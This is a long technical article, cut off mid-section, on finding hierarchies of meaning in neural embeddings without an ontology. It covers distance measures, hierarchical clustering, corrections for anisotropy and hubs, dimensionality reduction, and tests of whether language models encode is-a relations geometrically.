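# Finding Hierarchies of Meaning in Neural Embeddings Without an Ontology, and Testing Whether They Are Interpretable

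## Embeddings, distances and trees

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder assigns to an item such as a word, document, image or sound clip. Training tends to put items with related meanings close together, so the distances between embeddings carry information about meaning. Hierarchical clustering uses those distances to sort items into a tree of nested groups. For example, it might group cats with dogs, then both with sparrows, and keep all the animals apart from the vehicles. Researchers build such trees to see how a network arranges its material, and many want to do so without giving the method an ontology, a ready-made classification, to copy. The groups in the tree need not be kinds of thing in the ordinary sense, although it is easy to assume they are.

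### Vectors and distances

Linguists noticed in the 1950s, before neural embeddings existed, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) starts with the simplest vector based on this observation, a row of counts. Each count is the number of times another word appears within a few words of the target word. In Wikipedia, the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer" are (442, 8, 2) around "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) around "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) around "information".

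Neural word embeddings are learned through training and are shorter than count-based vectors, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long. Word2vec, a widely used method, trains a classifier to predict whether one word will occur near another, then discards the predictions and keeps the classifier's weights as the embeddings. The individual numbers in such a vector have no clear meaning, but a reader can use the vector's position relative to the others.

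The usual comparison looks at the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of that angle:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without dividing by the lengths, frequent words would look similar to nearly everything because their count vectors are longer. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions. On the counts above, the distance from "information" to "digital" is 0.004, and to "cherry" it is 0.982.

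An item's nearest neighbours are the items at the smallest distances from it. The table below gives invented cosine distances between six words.

| | cat | dog | sparrow | jaguar | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| sparrow | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| jaguar | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
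| car | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.14 |
| truck | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0 |

"Jaguar" names an animal and a make of car, and a single vector represents both meanings. Its nearest neighbour is "car", at a distance of 0.26, followed by "cat" at 0.28. The relation is not mutual, since the nearest neighbour of "car" is "truck". The distances also violate the triangle inequality, because "cat" and "car" are 0.70 apart while their distances to "jaguar" add up to only 0.54. Two items can therefore share a close neighbour and still have little to do with each other.

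### Reading a tree

The common way to turn such a table into a tree is to build it from the bottom up. The textbook page *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* (2008) describes this method, which starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. For N items, this takes N − 1 merges.

With "jaguar" left out for now, "cat" and "dog" merge first, at a distance of 0.10, then "car" and "truck" at 0.14. The next step needs a linkage, a rule for the distance between groups. This example uses the average distance over all pairs of members, one from each group. "Sparrow" then joins the cat-dog group at 0.32, the average of 0.30 and 0.34, and the animals join the vehicles at 0.68.

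```
0.68  all five
      ├── 0.32  cat, dog, sparrow
      │         ├── 0.10  cat, dog
      │         └── sparrow
      └── 0.14  car, truck
```

The leaves are single words, and the root is the group that contains all of them. Each number is a merge height, the distance at which two groups joined. The merge height of the smallest group containing two items shows how far apart they are in the tree, and the order in which the branches are drawn doesn't matter.

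Cutting the tree at one height produces a flat set of groups. A cut at 0.20 gives three groups, one of which contains only "sparrow", and a cut at 0.50 gives two. In the textbook's example, one cut divides 30 news documents into 24 groups and another divides them into 12. The procedure does not determine which cut is right.

A tree also loses some information about the distances. Five items have ten distances between them, but their tree has only four heights. If we include "jaguar" again, the same averaging rule groups it with "car" and "truck" at 0.31. "Jaguar" and "cat" are then in the same group only at the root, at a height of 0.59, although their distance in the table is 0.28.

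The procedure always returns a complete set of nested groups, even if the table is filled with random numbers, so the existence of a tree is no evidence that the items have a hierarchy.

### An early tree from a network

The evidence has to come from what the groups contain. In an early demonstration, *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a small network to predict each next word in 10,000 generated sentences of two or three words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29. The network had 150 hidden units, the internal values between input and output. Each word's input code had a different single bit switched on, so every pair of codes was equally similar and the codes contained no information about grammar or meaning.

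After six passes through the text, Elman froze the network and ran the sentences through once more to record the hidden activations. Elman averaged the activations for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs separated from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they need a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split further into humans and other animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included separate groups for things that break and things to eat. Elman called this hierarchy "soft" because some categories were far apart while others had no sharp boundary between them.

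Elman had generated the sentences using classes such as human nouns and verbs of destruction, which determined where each word could appear. The tree therefore recovered a classification he had built into the data. The experiment is a fair test of whether prediction alone can reveal hidden classes, but it is weaker evidence about what happens with ordinary text.

In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a problem with averaging a word's hidden activations over its contexts. The activations depend heavily on the words that came just before, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Their averages would therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing. The remedy in the footnote is to cluster the individual occurrences and check that each lies closest to other occurrences of the same word.

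Elman's follow-up shows how strongly context affects where a word is placed. Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", whose code was new to the network, and did no further training. "Zog" ended up in the position "man" had held. Elman took this as a sign that context is a large part of meaning, which is reasonable, but the result is equally consistent with Plate's worry.

### Why researchers want such trees now

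Embeddings are now used in search engines, recommendation systems and image classifiers. In *One Swallow Does Not Make a Summer*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that people mostly treat embeddings as black boxes. Accuracy figures do not help much with this, because they measure how often an encoder distinguishes cats from dogs but not what else it represents as similar to a cat.

*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest practical case for extracting trees from embeddings. It studies encoders that place images and text in one shared space. A tree can expose a grouping that a person would find odd or biased, such as man and woman grouped by their hair rather than as persons. Engineers can also compare the tree with human knowledge and correct it if necessary. A classifier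 that follows the tree downward can return the path "animal, mammal, cat" instead of just "cat", or stop at "mammal" when it has no good reason to be more specific. Within language models, hierarchies are needed partly to organize the very long, unordered lists of features produced by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

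### Nesting by similarity and is-a relations

Most of these uses assume that a group higher in the tree is a more general kind. This is a claim about is-a relations, which are defined more strictly than closeness. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Word Senses and WordNet* that a sense A has an is-a relation to a sense B if everything that is A is also B. The relation is usually transitive. For example, if every sparrow is a bird and every bird is an animal, then every sparrow is an animal. The relation also has a direction, since many birds are not sparrows.

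Cosine distance is symmetric. The distance from "sparrow" to "bird" equals the distance from "bird" to "sparrow", so a table of distances doesn't show which of the two includes the other. Adding the word "animal" to the six would create a seventh leaf, perhaps one that merges early with "dog", rather than a parent node above "cat", "dog" and "sparrow". A reader still has to name the group that contains those three.

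Closeness also comes from many relations besides is-a. Jurafsky and Martin point out that one of the nearest neighbours of "up" is often "down", since opposites are alike in almost every respect but one. "Coffee" and "cup" are associated because people drink coffee from cups. Jurafsky and Martin also list the words closest to "frog" in one set of word embeddings, which are "frogs", "toad", several scientific names of frog groups, and "lizard". The ranking mixes a plural, some narrower kinds and a different animal, and doesn't show how each is related to "frog".

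Ambiguous words add a further mismatch, because is-a relations hold between word senses. WordNet, a large database of English word senses, places "bass" the singer under singer and person, and "bass" the instrument under instrument and artifact. These two chains meet only at the very abstract entry "whole, unit". A tree built from one vector per word has to put "bass" in a single place, as it did with "jaguar".

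Schwalbe and colleagues set out an argument, with its assumptions, for expecting the two hierarchies to coincide anyway. They assume that each concept is represented by a point in the embedding space and that cosine distance tracks similarity of meaning. If every cat is an animal, the region of animals must cover the region of cats. The vector for "animal" should then lie near the average of the vectors for its subkinds, and merging the nearest groups should recover the parent concepts. But this reasoning starts from kinds and infers their regions, so it does not guarantee that a region covering two neighbouring groups corresponds to any kind. In one of their trees, built from image embeddings of ten everyday classes, bird and deer merged, and the automatic naming step labelled the pair "avifaunal", a word for bird life.

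Mathematics allows a sharp test because exact definitions determine which kinds of structure include which others. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, drew a graph of 101 mathematical structures, with an arrow from one to another when every instance of the first is an instance of the second. For each structure, Gangloff computed a concept vector by taking a language model's average activation on texts about that structure and subtracting the average over all concepts. The vectors reflected how many steps apart two structures are in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows, but did not reflect which way the arrows point. Simple statistics of the words in the same texts captured this closeness as well or better, and once Gangloff removed the part that those statistics explain, the concept vectors no longer reflected closeness.

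A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, could detect whether a given object was an instance of a given structure. Concept vectors built in a different way also recovered this relation, so the loss came from the averaging method. The result covers only one kind of vector in one unusual domain and does not rule out is-a relations in other embeddings. But it does mean that closeness is poor evidence for is-a relations, even when it matches a human hierarchy well.

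### What "without an external ontology" excludes

In this literature, an ontology is a formal description of a domain's concepts, the relations between them and the assumptions that hold in the domain. WordNet's is-a links often serve as one. A method discovers a hierarchy without an ontology if it forms the groups using only the embeddings and its own settings. That rules out using is-a links or a list of parent categories, and training on known parent-child pairs. It should also rule out trying many settings and keeping the tree that best fits a reference taxonomy, because the taxonomy would then help determine the hierarchy.

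Human categories can still influence the results before and after the grouping. Sun and colleagues say that their method finds hierarchies "without supervision or external ontologies", which is true of its merging step, where the groups with the closest centres are joined. But they had already used human labels to filter the data. From a news collection with four labelled classes, they kept only the names that occur in a single class, to reduce noise from names like Reuters that appear in all four. This removes exactly the names that would blur the divisions between the top branches. They then scored the groups against a hierarchy that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, had written under instructions that fixed the same four classes as its top level. Neither step changes how the merging works, but they probably make a good score easier to get.

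Schwalbe and colleagues use labels even earlier, since each leaf is the average embedding of a class that people had already defined, such as the images labelled "horse". The names of the larger groups come from WordNet, and the scores come from three human-made ontologies. The clustering contributes the arrangement of the given classes, and this is the part that can be credited to the embeddings. But human categories also influence the encoder, since models of this type learn from images paired with captions, and people who write captions tend to name kinds of things.

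## Choosing and preparing the embeddings

Before clustering, researchers have to decide what the leaves of the tree are, which encoder to use for their vectors, and how to adjust those vectors. These decisions can change the groups more than the clustering method does.

### What counts as an item

A word is the simplest item, but a raw vocabulary contains many forms of the same word. In *Parameter Free Hierarchical Graph-Based Clustering for Analyzing Continuous Word Embeddings*, Trost and Klakow (2017) linked each of the three million entries in a published word2vec vocabulary to its nearest neighbour and treated each connected set as a group. One group contained "falling", "Falling", "Plummeting" and "Plunging", along with their opposite, "skyrockets". Another contained capitalised fillers such as "Well", "Okay" and "Uh". Most groups made sense, but for a tree of kinds of things, it is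 better to merge spelling variants and inflected forms first.

With longer texts, it is harder to decide how much to put into one vector. Encoders usually pool a text, for example by averaging the vectors of its words. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of mixing subjects. Lengthening a text by repeating the same content crowded the embeddings together only mildly and did little harm to neighbour searches, whereas joining sentences with different meanings crowded them strongly and changed many of the neighbours. It is therefore better to split a document about two subjects into two passages, even if they end up on different branches of the hierarchy.

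The hierarchy can also depend on which part of each text is embedded. *Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the passages of 36,081 job advertisements into team context, tasks and qualifications, then embedded these parts separately and in every combination. An advertisement can list a statistics degree as a qualification without listing statistical modelling as a task, so a tree of qualifications need not match a tree of tasks. In plots of the vectors, the groups were clearest for qualifications, while those for team context overlapped in the middle.

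Images raise the same problem. A single vector for a photograph of a dog on a sofa mixes information about both objects. Crops or small patches can separate them, but many patches will show only a bit of fur or cushion. *MINER* (2026), a method for finding rare objects in images, uses several crops of each image.

Duplicates form tight groups only because they repeat the same text, and each copy counts in every average. Cao and colleagues removed 276 copies posted on the same date. They also rejected any grouping in which one company supplied more than 20% of a group's training advertisements, which limits the effect of repeats that the date rule misses. Language can also dominate a tree. Haschka and Bakarji (2026), in *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora*, kept only English texts because they expected different languages to end up on different branches.

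### Encoder, prompt and layer

A tree can show only distinctions that the encoder represents strongly, which is why Haschka and Bakarji's tree of film reviews barely separated praise from criticism. *TopiCLEAR* (2025) tests how much the encoder matters by clustering four text collections with three small encoders. The scores below are the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and human topic labels, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

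| Encoder | Newsgroup posts | News titles | Reddit | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.588 | 0.489 | 0.462 | 0.382 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.533 | 0.419 | 0.347 | 0.306 |
| e5-small-v2 | 0.586 | 0.457 | 0.323 | 0.365 |

On Reddit, the choice of encoder changed the score by up to 0.139, while switching the clustering method from k-means to a Gaussian mixture changed it by only 0.010. The first and third encoders scored almost the same on newsgroup posts but very differently on Reddit, so a good result on one collection is only weak evidence of how an encoder will do on another. These scores are for flat groups, and the upper levels of a tree could behave differently. Choosing the encoder on a different collection, or before looking at the labels, keeps human labels out of the tree.

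Some recent encoders take an instruction along with the text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) used "Identify the topic or theme of Reddit posts based on the titles" for one clustering task. This instruction directs the encoder to favour topic over, say, tone, though it is not an ontology.

Encoders made for comparing texts produce one vector per text. With an ordinary language model, the user must choose a layer (one of the model's successive processing stages) and a method for pooling the token vectors into one. For a separate analysis using a sparse autoencoder, Cao and colleagues used layer 19 of a Llama model because they followed their toolkit's configuration. This practical choice doesn't show that layer 19 gives the best groups. Trying several layers and checking which branches persist is safer.

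Pooling can fail badly. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) tests the vectors that the language model DeBERTa produces for the marker at the start of each text. With the richer invoice texts, the groups followed vector length rather than the meaning of the invoices. Comparing the groups with vector length and text length is a quick way to catch this.

### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

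Anisotropy means that vectors spread unevenly across directions, often crowding into a narrow cone, which makes unrelated items look alike. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders and found that random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996 in GPT-2, an early language model. A tree built from such vectors has nearly all its merge heights in a tiny range near zero.

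A simple test for crowding is to scale every embedding to length 1 and average them to get the mean vector μ. The average cosine between two randomly chosen items is then about |μ|², so a long mean vector indicates crowding. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found mean vectors with lengths from 0.19 to 0.85 in the five encoders they examined most closely, which correspond to average cosines from about 0.04 to 0.72.

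The usual remedy begins with centring, which subtracts the mean from each embedding x:

x̃ = x − μ

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, then remove the D leading components:

x′ = x̃ − [(u₁ · x̃) u₁ + … + (u_D · x̃) u_D]

The principal components u₁, u₂ and so on are unit vectors at right angles to each other, ordered from most to least by how much the centred embeddings vary along them. Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about 1% of the number of dimensions.

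In the invented example below, the first number is the same for every word, the second reflects how common the word is, and the third separates animals from vehicles. The mean is (10, 0, 0), and the leading component is the direction of the second number.

| | Original | Centred | Leading component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| ocelot | (10, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
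| car | (10, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| hovercraft | (10, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Cosine distance, cat to ocelot | 0.164 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Cosine distance, cat to car | 0.018 | 0.2 | 2 |

In this example, centring multiplies every distance by 11 but leaves their order unchanged, so "cat" still merges with "car". Only removing the leading component puts the two animals together. The example is realistic in one respect, because Mu and Viswanath found that the leading components of word vectors largely reflect word frequency. But if the second number had separated living things from artefacts, removing the leading component would have deleted the top division of the tree.

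The evidence supports a light correction for crowded encoders. Mu and Viswanath clustered lists of words from known categories and measured the share of words placed in the right category. On one list, the correction raised this share from 72.0% to 81.7% for word2vec but left it at 86.6% for GloVe, another set of word vectors. Parupudi measured the rank correlation between cosines and human labels for pairs of sentences. Removing ten components raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 in the nine crowded encoders and lowered it by 0.014 in the ten well-spread ones. Removing ten random directions had little effect.

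Stronger corrections can do harm. Whitening rescales all the principal components to equal variance, and in Ren and colleagues' tests it lowered the average benchmark score of each of the five encoders, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) explains that embeddings cannot be perfectly evenly spread and also form clusters. The invoice study supports this. Subtracting each group's own mean left the embeddings almost evenly spread, so differences between the groups had caused much of the unevenness.

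Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, directly tested how anisotropy affects clustering and found a limited effect. Centring the embeddings is therefore a reasonable default with cosine distance. Removing components makes sense only if a few directions dominate and the hierarchy's top branches have been compared with and without those components.

### Items that are neighbours of too many others

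A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. One can test for hubs by listing the five nearest neighbours of every item and counting how often each item appears. The average count is always five, so the test is how unequal the counts are. *GICDM* (2026) reports that, in embeddings of ImageNet photographs from the encoder DINOv2, the top 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% would never appear. The DINOv2 result was the mildest case in the comparison.

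Words show the same pattern. In Trost and Klakow's data, about 1.8 million of the three million words (60%) were not the nearest neighbour of any other word. We'd expect 37% if each word's nearest neighbour were chosen at random. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes hubs to their central position, because points near the middle of the data are closer to everything else.

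A hub can join largely unrelated groups, especially in methods that follow links between neighbours. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) and *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) mention that hubs can damage clustering, although the first is about word prediction and the second is about fast neighbour search.

Centring can help by removing the advantage of a central position. Another remedy lowers the similarity scores of items that are close to everything. *MINER* does this with a formula called CSLS, which for a single collection becomes:

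s(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours. Suppose x has a cosine of 0.65 with a hub and 0.62 with an ordinary item y. If r is 0.80 for the hub and 0.60 for both x and y, the corrected score is −0.10 for the hub and 0.04 for y, so y becomes the nearer neighbour. In *MINER*'s image searches, results were nearly the same for k between 5 and 20. The scores are similarities and can be negative, so most clustering methods will need them converted into distances.

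### Distances that become nearly equal

As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest items can become almost equally far away. If an item's d coordinates are independent and normally distributed, distances between items typically vary by about 1/√(2d) of their average, which is 22% with 10 dimensions and 2.2% with 1,000. Small errors can then change which items merge first.

High dimensionality affects real embeddings less than their number of coordinates suggests, because the coordinates are not independent. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary, from each item's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The encoder gte-Qwen2 produces 3,584 numbers per text, but the intrinsic dimension of its embeddings was about 11 with clustering instructions and 32 to 38 with instructions for search or similarity.

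If typical nearest-neighbour distances are nearly the same as the distances between random pairs, reducing the dimensions or changing the instruction may help. Another option is a distance measure that limits the influence of large coordinates, for example by comparing the rank order of the coordinates. Parupudi found that the best such measure improved rank correlation by 0.055 over cosine for crowded encoders, but by only 0.001 for well-spread ones.

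### Clustering in fewer dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the leading components and drops the rest, whereas the correction for crowding removes the leading components. Either can work, because the leading components contain useful distinctions in some encoders and mostly noise in others. UMAP is a nonlinear method designed to preserve each item's neighbours. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared PCA and UMAP on gte-Qwen2 embeddings, averaging scores over three clustering tasks. The scores measure agreement with known labels from 0 to 100, and the full vectors scored 68.40.

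| Dimensions kept | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.64 | 53.16 |
| 8 | 62.93 | 65.25 |
| 32 | 67.81 | 65.49 |
| 128 | 68.40 | 65.49 |
| 1,024 | 68.48 | 65.32 |

UMAP was better than PCA at very low dimensions, but it never reached the score of the full vectors. PCA matched that score with 128 dimensions, under 4% of the original number. In *TopiCLEAR*, using PCA to reduce the vectors to 64 dimensions raised the Reddit score from 0.411 to 0.462. Haschka and Bakarji likewise preferred PCA to full cosine distance, though they judged the trees by eye.

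Keeping only the first 128 numbers of each vector is riskier. It lowered gte-Qwen2's score by about 0.8 points, but it lowered the score of E5-large, a smaller encoder, by about 13. Developers train some encoders, known as Matryoshka models, so that their vectors stay useful when shortened this way.

These scores come from flat groups, so they could miss damage to the lower branches of a tree. PCA favours directions that separate large parts of the collection. A direction that distinguishes two small groups may contribute little to the total variance and be dropped.

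### How UMAP creates gaps

UMAP first links each item to its nearest neighbours in the full space, commonly 15. It measures closeness relative to each item's surroundings, so links have similar strength in sparse and dense regions. It then places the items in fewer dimensions and repeatedly pulls linked items together and pushes others apart. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) finds that the pull mainly determines whether groups form and the push mainly sets the spacing between them.

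The links don't directly record how far apart unlinked items were, so the width of a gap on the map is a poor guide to the original distance. This is a serious problem for a tree because its upper merge heights depend on distances between groups. UMAP can also split a continuous region where the links are sparse, which makes one group look like two.

*Reconsidering the dynamical states of galaxy clusters using PCA and UMAP* (2024) describes UMAP as keeping distant groups apart, but the gaps between groups are not necessarily in proportion to the original distances. *ClusterGraph* (2024) checked a map of protein measurements from mice against the original ten dimensions. A group that looked isolated on the map was not isolated in the original data, while another near the centre of the map was much farther from the rest. *DRtool* (2025) found that, in a sample of 1,500 handwritten digits, UMAP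 split one group from the full space into two and merged two others. The original groups came from k-means, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which version was right.

*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) measures the distortion from UMAP, using land-use data for 100 cities instead of neural embeddings. Across 54 combinations of settings and random seeds, the overlap between each city's ten nearest neighbours before and after UMAP was only 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 means the same neighbours. Groups found by the same clustering method before and after UMAP had an adjusted Rand index of 0.34 to 0.61, where 1 means identical groups and about 0 means chance agreement. All the maps had two dimensions, and using more would probably reduce the distortion.

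*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering after UMAP produced 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning, while clustering without UMAP produced 139 groups that were easier to interpret but covered fewer of the samples.

UMAP does help in some cases. Cao and colleagues scored their groups by how much more similar the advertisements' wording was within groups than between them. This is a fair check because it doesn't use the UMAP coordinates. For qualifications, the score rose from about 0.010 with the original vectors to 0.047 with UMAP, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both values are low, so the groups still overlapped heavily in wording. UMAP also doesn't guarantee that every item will be grouped. In *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary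 Debates* (2026), a density-based method left 41.7% of the speeches ungrouped after UMAP.

The safest approach is to build the tree from the full vectors or a moderate PCA reduction and to use UMAP for pictures. If UMAP is part of the method, it is worth running with several seeds, since *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that identical settings can give different maps. Groups that also appear in the full space are more trustworthy.

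### Settings to record

Someone repeating the work needs the following details.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Items | Definition of an item, parts of the text or image used, languages, filters, rule for duplicates, and counts before and after |
| Encoder | Exact model and version, layer, pooling, instruction, input limit, and treatment of longer texts |
| Corrections | Scaling to length 1, data used to compute the mean, number of components removed, and any correction for hubs |
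| Reduction | Method, dimensions kept, variance kept by PCA, UMAP's neighbour count, minimum distance and starting positions, and random seeds |
| Grouping | Distance, clustering method and all its settings |

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) is a useful example of how to record these settings. It found each text's 15 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in the full 384 dimensions, then used PCA to reduce the vectors to 50 dimensions, which kept 71.1% of the variance for comments and 59.1% for posts. UMAP then reduced these to five dimensions. The minimum cluster size was 150 for comments and 50 for posts, and the other clustering settings were left at their defaults. Defaults can change between releases, so the record should also include software versions.

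## Checking whether the space holds a hierarchy

Merging produces a tree from any data, so it helps to check first whether the embeddings contain a hierarchy at all. Standard merging always gives a binary tree, in which every group splits into two. For items that are all equally far apart, the right answer is instead a star tree, in which every item hangs directly from the root. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) proposes a method that can return either kind. Significance tests for single splits, such as those in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025), need a finished tree. Checking before merging means testing the vectors themselves, which requires some idea of what a hierarchy looks like in a vector space.

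### Right angles between general and specific concepts

The best-known proposal, from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), concerns the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a context vector, and it has an unembedding vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product of a token's unembedding vector with the context vector, the more likely that token is to come next.

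Suppose that adding some "animal" vector to the context makes animal words more likely. Ideally, this should not affect whether the text is about a mammal or a bird. The addition raises each token's score by the dot product of the animal vector and the token's unembedding vector, so this product has to be the same for "dog" and "sparrow". Park and colleagues prove that if such ideal vectors exist, the vector a for a general concept is at right angles to the step from it to the vector m for a more specific one:

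a · (m − a) = 0

For example, suppose the vector for animal is (1, 0, 0), for mammal (1, 1, 0) and for bird (1, 0, 1). Suppose also that "dog" has the unembedding vector (1, 1, −1) and "sparrow" has (1, −1, 1). Adding the animal vector raises the scores of both words by 1, so their relative odds stay the same. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. The cosine between mammal and bird is 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. This overlap could make such features hard to separate, which is one motive for hierarchical sparse autoencoders.

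Park and colleagues represent a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category vector at each corner. Mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and four categories form a pyramid with triangular faces.

The right angles depend on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembedding vectors, so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

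Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over the whole vocabulary.

They tested the idea on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet that each cover at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far the held-out 30% and random words extend along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and nonmembers 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

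They also moved context vectors from plant towards animal. This changed the score difference between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, but the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The cosines between parent vectors and the steps to their children were close to 0, as the theorem predicts.

The experiment starts with WordNet's word lists, so it tests for a known hierarchy rather than discovering one. It also covers only the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question.

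### Random concepts produce right angles too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated words. These categories produced the same right angles and polytopes, and so did opposites such as joy and sadness. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

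Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In n dimensions, their cosines average 0 and typically differ from it by about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Raw unembedding vectors are less evenly spread because a few shared directions dominate them. Whitening removes this dominance and brings the vectors closer to the random case.

If all the word vectors were exactly at right angles, any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Take "carrot", "violin" and "Tuesday" as a category, and "carrot" and "violin" as a subcategory. Give each word a unit vector along its own axis and represent each category by the average of its words:

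- category: a = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
- subcategory: m = (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- step between them: m − a = (1/6, 1/6, −1/3)

The product a · (m − a) is 1/18 + 1/18 − 1/9 = 0. It is also zero for any other list of words and any part of that list. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they can come close enough for the result to hold approximately.

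The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, whatever they represent. Other vectors will almost never fall inside it, because the triangle is two-dimensional and the space has thousands of dimensions.

Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and included three controls. One replaced each parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from 0. They took this as evidence that high dimensionality does not explain the right angles, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If two unrelated vectors p and c are at right angles and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, so a random parent would fail the test even in a space with no semantic structure.

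The second control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, and the right angles remained, as in the carrot example. The third control combined this shuffling with separate random samples of 70% of each category's words, so a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. With these samples, the cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. A short calculation agrees with the shuffled result. If the words are at right angles to each other and the parent category is twice as large as the child, averaging such samples gives an expected cosine of −0.24.

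Real categories pass the third control because their words share a component, so different samples have similar averages. The held-out words that scored close to 1 support the same conclusion, since knowing where some words in a random list lie would not help predict where the others do. The objection therefore rules out right angles and polytopes as evidence of a hierarchy. Many WordNet categories do have their own directions, but this is evidence only that words form groups, which need not be nested.

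The right angles also did not appear when Gangloff applied the same estimator to the hierarchy of mathematical structures described earlier. Those concepts often have names several tokens long, and their vectors come from whole texts, so this result limits how far the pattern extends but does not contradict the original finding.

### How word counts can produce a hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a more specific signature and a reason to expect it. They measure how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

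M(i, j) = 2 [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. In English Wikipedia, its average falls with the number of steps d between two nouns in WordNet, roughly following

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

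Each extra step reduces the value to about 29% of what it was. The rest of the theory follows from assuming that M depends only on this distance. Consider a tree with four leaves:

```
organism
├── plant
│   ├── flower
│   └── tree
└── animal
    ├── bird
    └── fish
```

"Flower" is one step from "plant" (M = 0.57), two from "tree" (M = 0.17), three from "animal" (M = 0.05) and four from "bird" (M = 0.01). Its value with itself is 1.97. Filling in all the pairs gives a seven-by-seven table.

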